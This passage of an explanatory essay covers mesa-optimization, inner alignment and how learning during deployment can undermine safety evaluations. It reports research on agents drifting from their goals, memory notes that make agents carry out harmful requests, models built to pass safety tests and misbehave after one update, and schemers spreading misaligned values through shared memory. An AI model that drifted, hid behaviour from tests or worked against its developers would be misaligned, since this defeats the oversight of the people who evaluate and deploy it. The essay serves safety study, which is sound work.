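The second term is not divided by $N$ because the inner algorithm can apply all its optimization power to the situation it is in. Suppose $P=100$ and, for illustration, $f(x)=x^2$. With one situation, the best $x$ is 0.5, so nearly all of $P$ should go to optimizing behavior directly. With ten situations, the best $x$ is 5, for a total of 12.5 bits, compared with 10 bits without an inner optimizer. With 20 situations, all of $P$ should go to the inner optimizer.

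Varied tasks therefore favour mesa-optimization, as does a bias towards simple networks, because a short search procedure can replace a long list of responses. Penalising computing time or building a search into the system by hand makes it less likely. Hubinger and colleagues also expected memory to favour mesa-optimization, and called a network that stores information from one episode to the next "completely hypothetical". Language-model agents now do something similar when they reread their own notes. Memory and varied tasks were also among Botvinick's conditions for a network to start learning in its activations, so similar kinds of training may encourage both this learning and mesa-optimization.

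A mesa-optimizer's objective can differ from the training objective because training evaluates only what the network does. Suppose an agent receives a reward for reaching doors in mazes, and every door in training is red. An agent that seeks doors and one that seeks red things earn the same reward. In a maze with blue doors and red furniture, the second agent will use its navigation skills to reach the furniture instead of a door.

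Inner alignment is the problem of making the learned objective match the training objective, and outer alignment is the problem of making the training objective match what people want. The racing game has an outer alignment problem because an agent scores more by circling than by finishing. The maze has an inner alignment problem because people rewarded the right thing but the agent learned a different objective. Hubinger and colleagues were most concerned about a mesa-optimizer capable enough to act aligned while pursuing a different objective. They did not think the systems of 2019 contained dangerous mesa-optimizers, and did not know whether future systems would.

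### Two meanings of one word

The term has since acquired a second use. In 2022, von Oswald and colleagues wrote that trained transformers "become mesa-optimizers", meaning that the transformers fit a model to their input by gradient descent. In later work on sequences, where the inner objective was prediction error, the group took the word from Hubinger's paper. But they described their result as a toy model of the phenomenon and said that it needs more study outside controlled experiments.

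Commenters on *Paper: Transformers learn in-context by gradient descent*, a forum post about the 2022 results, disagreed over what the results show. One, davidad, saw "strong empirical evidence that mesa-optimizers are real in practice". Another, nostalgebraist, thought it vacuous to call something an optimizer if it cannot take on a different objective, because any program maximizes some function if you can choose the function afterwards.

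The attention layer from the earlier worked example illustrates the objection. After the examples (1, 2) and (2, 4), it predicted 3.0 for an input of 3, the result of one step of gradient descent on the squared error. One step on the absolute error would give a coefficient of $0.1(1+2)=0.3$ and a prediction of 0.9. Nobody can switch the layer to the absolute error by changing one part, because the squared error is implicit in how the layer multiplies its inputs and isn't stored separately.

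These experiments remove one doubt about Hubinger's argument by showing that gradient descent can find weights that carry out an optimization procedure. They are not evidence that such a procedure would aim at anything in the outside world, because the networks took no actions and their inner objective concerned only how well a small model fitted some numbers. Evidence for mesa-optimization in Hubinger's sense would have to show a network comparing possible actions by their consequences.

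### Does a dangerous learner have to search?

Abram Demski, an alignment researcher, distinguishes search from control. A search process evaluates many possibilities and picks one. A controller, such as a thermostat or a missile guidance system, moves towards a target from moment to moment and cannot test alternatives before acting. The networks that learned to play bandits may be controllers, in which case a definition based on search would exclude them.

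Demski thinks a controller that learns could be a problem, although controllers seem less worrying because they don't plan using a model of the world. An inner reinforcement learner can adapt to situations its training never included, and it might use a reward signal of its own that gives faster feedback than the real one.

Suppose training on the red doors leaves an agent with an internal signal that responds to red, and a rule that repeats whatever the agent did just before the signal. The agent never compares plans. If it then works in a building where a red light comes on whenever an emergency exit opens, it will learn to open emergency exits. It didn't have this aim during training, so no test in a maze would have revealed it.

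A reply under *Matt Botvinick on the spontaneous emergence of learning* questions whether the distinction means much and points out that some inner searches, such as a bandit algorithm updating its estimates, are probably harmless. Hubinger and colleagues themselves say in a footnote that search may be neither necessary nor sufficient for the coherent but unsafe objectives that worry them. Finding out whether a network searches would therefore not settle whether it is safe.

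### Two learners that pass the same tests

The narrower argument applies even to a learner with no objective. Suppose a company's agent handles payment requests. It asks a manager about each request until it estimates a more than 99% chance that the manager would approve the next one. From then on, it pays without asking.

The company can choose between two such agents. Agent A counts every request so far. After $a$ approvals in $n$ requests, it estimates the chance of approval as $(a+1)/(n+2)$. Agent B uses the same formula but restarts its count after each refusal.

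After 98 requests or fewer, neither estimate can exceed 99/100. Both agents therefore ask every time, whatever the manager has answered, and so would an agent with a fixed rule to always ask. No test of that length can distinguish the three agents by their actions.

If the manager refuses ten requests and then approves 99 in a row, agent A's estimate is 100/111, or about 90%, and it keeps asking until it has seen 1,089 approvals in a row. Agent B's estimate is 100/101, just over 99%, so it pays the next request without asking. A fraudster could get a false invoice past agent B by sending 99 genuine ones first.

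Both rules are sensible, and neither agent is hiding anything. Someone who could read the agents' estimates could tell them apart after one refused request, because agent A's estimate would be 33%, while agent B would have restarted its count and returned to 50%. If nobody can read the estimates or the rule, people can find the difference only with tests that are long enough and contain the right history.

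The same can happen when experience changes a model's weights. A tiny network might multiply its input by one weight and then by another. With weights of 1 and 1, or of 10 and 0.1, its output always equals its input. Both versions are then trained for one step of size 0.1 on the same example, an input of 1 with a correct output of 2, using half the squared error as the loss. For that input, the first version's output rises from 1 to 1.21, and the second's rises from 1 to about 11.

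Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2026) prove in *Hair-Trigger Alignment* that even unlimited testing of a model's inputs and outputs cannot guarantee that the model will stay aligned after a single update, however harmless the training data. They also built language models that passed standard safety tests but misbehaved after one harmless update. Because they trained the models to do this, the experiment shows that such models can exist, but not that ordinary training produces them. In a short version of the paper, they conclude that any certification must examine the weights, the update rule or the behaviour after an update.

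### If the inner learner only predicts

One reply is that a language model's inner learner has a harmless objective because it only predicts text. For a model trained only to predict text, this is a reasonable answer to Hubinger's argument. It is weaker for agents such as LaMer's, whose further training rewards success over several attempts. It doesn't answer the narrower argument, because an agent's predictions determine its actions, and an accurate prediction of what comes next in a record can be a bad action.

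In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) tested this with a simulated stock market. They told agents to maximize profit, while messages from stakeholders pressed the agents to reduce emissions instead. Over 30 steps, GPT-4o-mini drifted from its goal, but seven newer models barely drifted. Menon and colleagues then had the newer models take over from GPT-4o-mini after its 30 steps, with its record in their context. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash, which had resisted the pressure before, now adopted GPT-4o-mini's drift. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently kept to the original goal.

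Some models also had trouble switching goals when they had records of their own earlier behaviour. After the models had pursued profit for 15 steps, the researchers changed the goal in the system prompt to reducing emissions. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept pursuing profit, while the version of Claude that reasons before it acts usually switched.

An earlier study in the same simulated market, *Technical Report: Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents* (2025), found some drift in every agent it tested. It also found evidence that agents become more prone to continuing patterns as the context grows. The newer models' steadiness under direct pressure is therefore an improvement, but passing the 30-step test did not show how a model would behave if its context held a different 30 steps.

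What a model reads or discusses can also change its opinions. In *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked models about moral dilemmas and safety questions before and after ten rounds of debate with another model. GPT-5's stated positions shifted in 54.7% of cases and Claude Sonnet 4's in 24.9%. Grok 4's shifted in 27.2% after it read long political texts. In tasks where the choice of tool implied an opinion, GPT-5 and Claude changed their choices in about 40% of cases after a debate. When one model tried to persuade another, stated positions shifted early, while behaviour kept changing as the conversation went on.

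A developer who tests a model only in fresh conversations will not learn what it would do at the end of a long one, when its answers may have changed. Such a change isn't always a fault, since a good argument should have some effect.

### Learning that outlasts the conversation

Another reply is that whatever a model learns from its context disappears with the context, so the next conversation starts from the tested model. In slides for her talk *What happens after we solve continual learning?* (2026), Stephanie Chan, who led the experiments on bursty data, lists this loss as a reason to want other kinds of learning. The reply is largely correct for a chat model without memory, and losing the context limits how far any drift can go.

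It fails for agents that keep notes. Herd (2025) argues in *LLM AGI will have memory, and memory changes alignment* that such agents will gather new beliefs and habits, so their alignment may change during use. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested a version of this in *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*. Their agents had fixed weights and kept short notes on harmless web tasks. The agents then received harmful requests, with the most relevant notes added to the prompt. As a control, the researchers replaced the notes with extra instructions of the same length. The table shows the percentage of harmful requests the agents carried out.

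| Model | No notes | With notes | Extra instructions instead |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 37 | 51 | 38 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17 | 22 | 17 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 48 | 64 | 49 |
| Qwen3-235B | 39 | 51 | 41 |
| Qwen3-8B | 65 | 79 | 68 |

The control shows that the content of the notes caused the change, not the length of the prompt. Zhao and colleagues reviewed cases in which an agent had become unsafe and found that most of the notes responsible described how to get things done. None of the notes came from tasks that called for a refusal. When the agents also had notes about refusing harmful tasks, they behaved more safely but started to refuse harmless tasks too.

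All of these notes were in plain language, and a person who checked them would have found nothing wrong. But nobody could read the rule the model used to turn notes into actions. Readable memory is therefore not enough to make an agent's learning legible, although here it did help the researchers work out the cause.

*Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) reports a larger effect in a programming agent based on Qwen3-Coder-480B. After three rounds of collecting strategies from ordinary programming problems, the agent refused 54.4% of requests for harmful code, down from 99.4%. The attack success rate rose less, from 0.6% to 20.6%, which means many of the requests it no longer refused still did not produce successful attacks.

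In another test, the researchers gave agents records of past actions and the feedback on them. In one example, customers had given good ratings after refunds, and the agent began to offer refunds that nobody had asked for. In more than 60% of cases, leading models chose the action with the best record over the one that served the user or the company. The researchers had written the 40 cases to bring out this conflict, so the figure is weak evidence of how often it arises in practice. But the test does show that an agent can acquire a new aim from its memory with no search beyond looking up what worked last time.

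Shao and colleagues also examined models that train on data they generate themselves. Safety scores fell in all of these models. The researchers tested two of them every ten steps and found that their scores declined gradually over 200 steps of training. A computer-use agent that chose its own training tasks lost its tendency to avoid phishing sites.

When a model's weights change, starting a new conversation no longer restores the model that people tested. In the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break*, Fazl Barez describes a programming assistant that learns from its users' corrections and, after six months, has different weights from the ones people evaluated.

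### Testing a system that keeps changing

Developers can run longer tests, but it is hard to know which histories to include. In the payments example, a longer test works once it includes a refusal followed by 99 approvals. Even with only two possible answers per request, there are $2^{109}$ different histories of 109 requests. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?*, a 2026 forum post, adds that a developer can fill an agent's memory with invented records, but that it is much harder to imitate months of events in which each one led to the next.

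In *Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories*, Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues propose letting many copies of a system learn in simulated environments, testing them at regular intervals, and using the results to train a monitor that predicts how a released copy will change. They identify two possible obstacles. Small differences in experience might grow until prediction is impossible, as in weather forecasting. The system might also have several stable patterns of behaviour, only some of which emerge in the simulations. Two runs that start almost the same and then diverge can reveal the first problem, and a single run can reveal the second, but no number of good runs can rule out either.

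Part of their solution is to choose learning rules that avoid these problems, such as contractive rules, under which the effects of different pasts shrink over time. Momentum is a simple example. Under the rule $v\leftarrow0.9v+g$, two copies that start 1 apart and then receive the same gradients are less than 0.0001 apart after 100 steps. Anyone who knows the rule can prove this without a test, whereas a developer who doesn't know it can only observe that copies have converged so far. Pacchiardi and colleagues also suggest limiting how much experience a system can accumulate, and pausing or reversing its learning when its behaviour becomes hard to predict.

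They acknowledge that it may be impossible to design a general-purpose system without these obstacles. Chan is blunter about current methods, warning in her slides that when models become dynamic, "much of AI evaluation and alignment goes out the window".

### People also rely on each other

Companies let employees make payments even though nobody can read the learning rule in an employee's brain. They manage the risk with spending limits, audits and second signatures. The same measures would work for the payment agents. A cap on payments made without approval limits the damage from agent B even if nobody ever discovers how it learns. Understanding how a learner learns is only one way to make it safe, and for many uses it may not be the easiest.

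But experience with people may be a poor guide. Managers have a lifetime of evidence about how people change at work, such as that people who bill by the hour can become less honest about their hours, but they have nothing comparable for a new model. Copies of an agent can also share one memory, so a bad lesson that one copy learns can reach all the others. Alex Mallen, in Redwood Research's *The case for countermeasures to memetic spread of misaligned values*, worries that updates to long-term memory could turn an AI that is aligned at release into a consistent schemer (a system that works against its developers while appearing to cooperate). Mallen thinks some of the plausible countermeasures would take fairly few resources.

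*How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* distinguishes limited, readable updates from unlimited, opaque ones. If updates are readable and limited, people can inspect, filter or delete an agent's memory, and a memory in plain language gives monitors something extra to check. The post expresses hope that companies will not release agents with unlimited, opaque updates to the public, and suggests that readable updates may be enough for most office work.

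Learning within a context window may not be enough for the hardest research. The post quotes Steven Byrnes, who argues that a system able to invent entire new fields without human help would have to keep changing its weights, because a context window could not hold the equivalent of centuries of new knowledge. Byrnes doubts that language models can learn this way at all. If other systems can, the most capable researchers among them would also be the ones whose learning is hardest for people to check.
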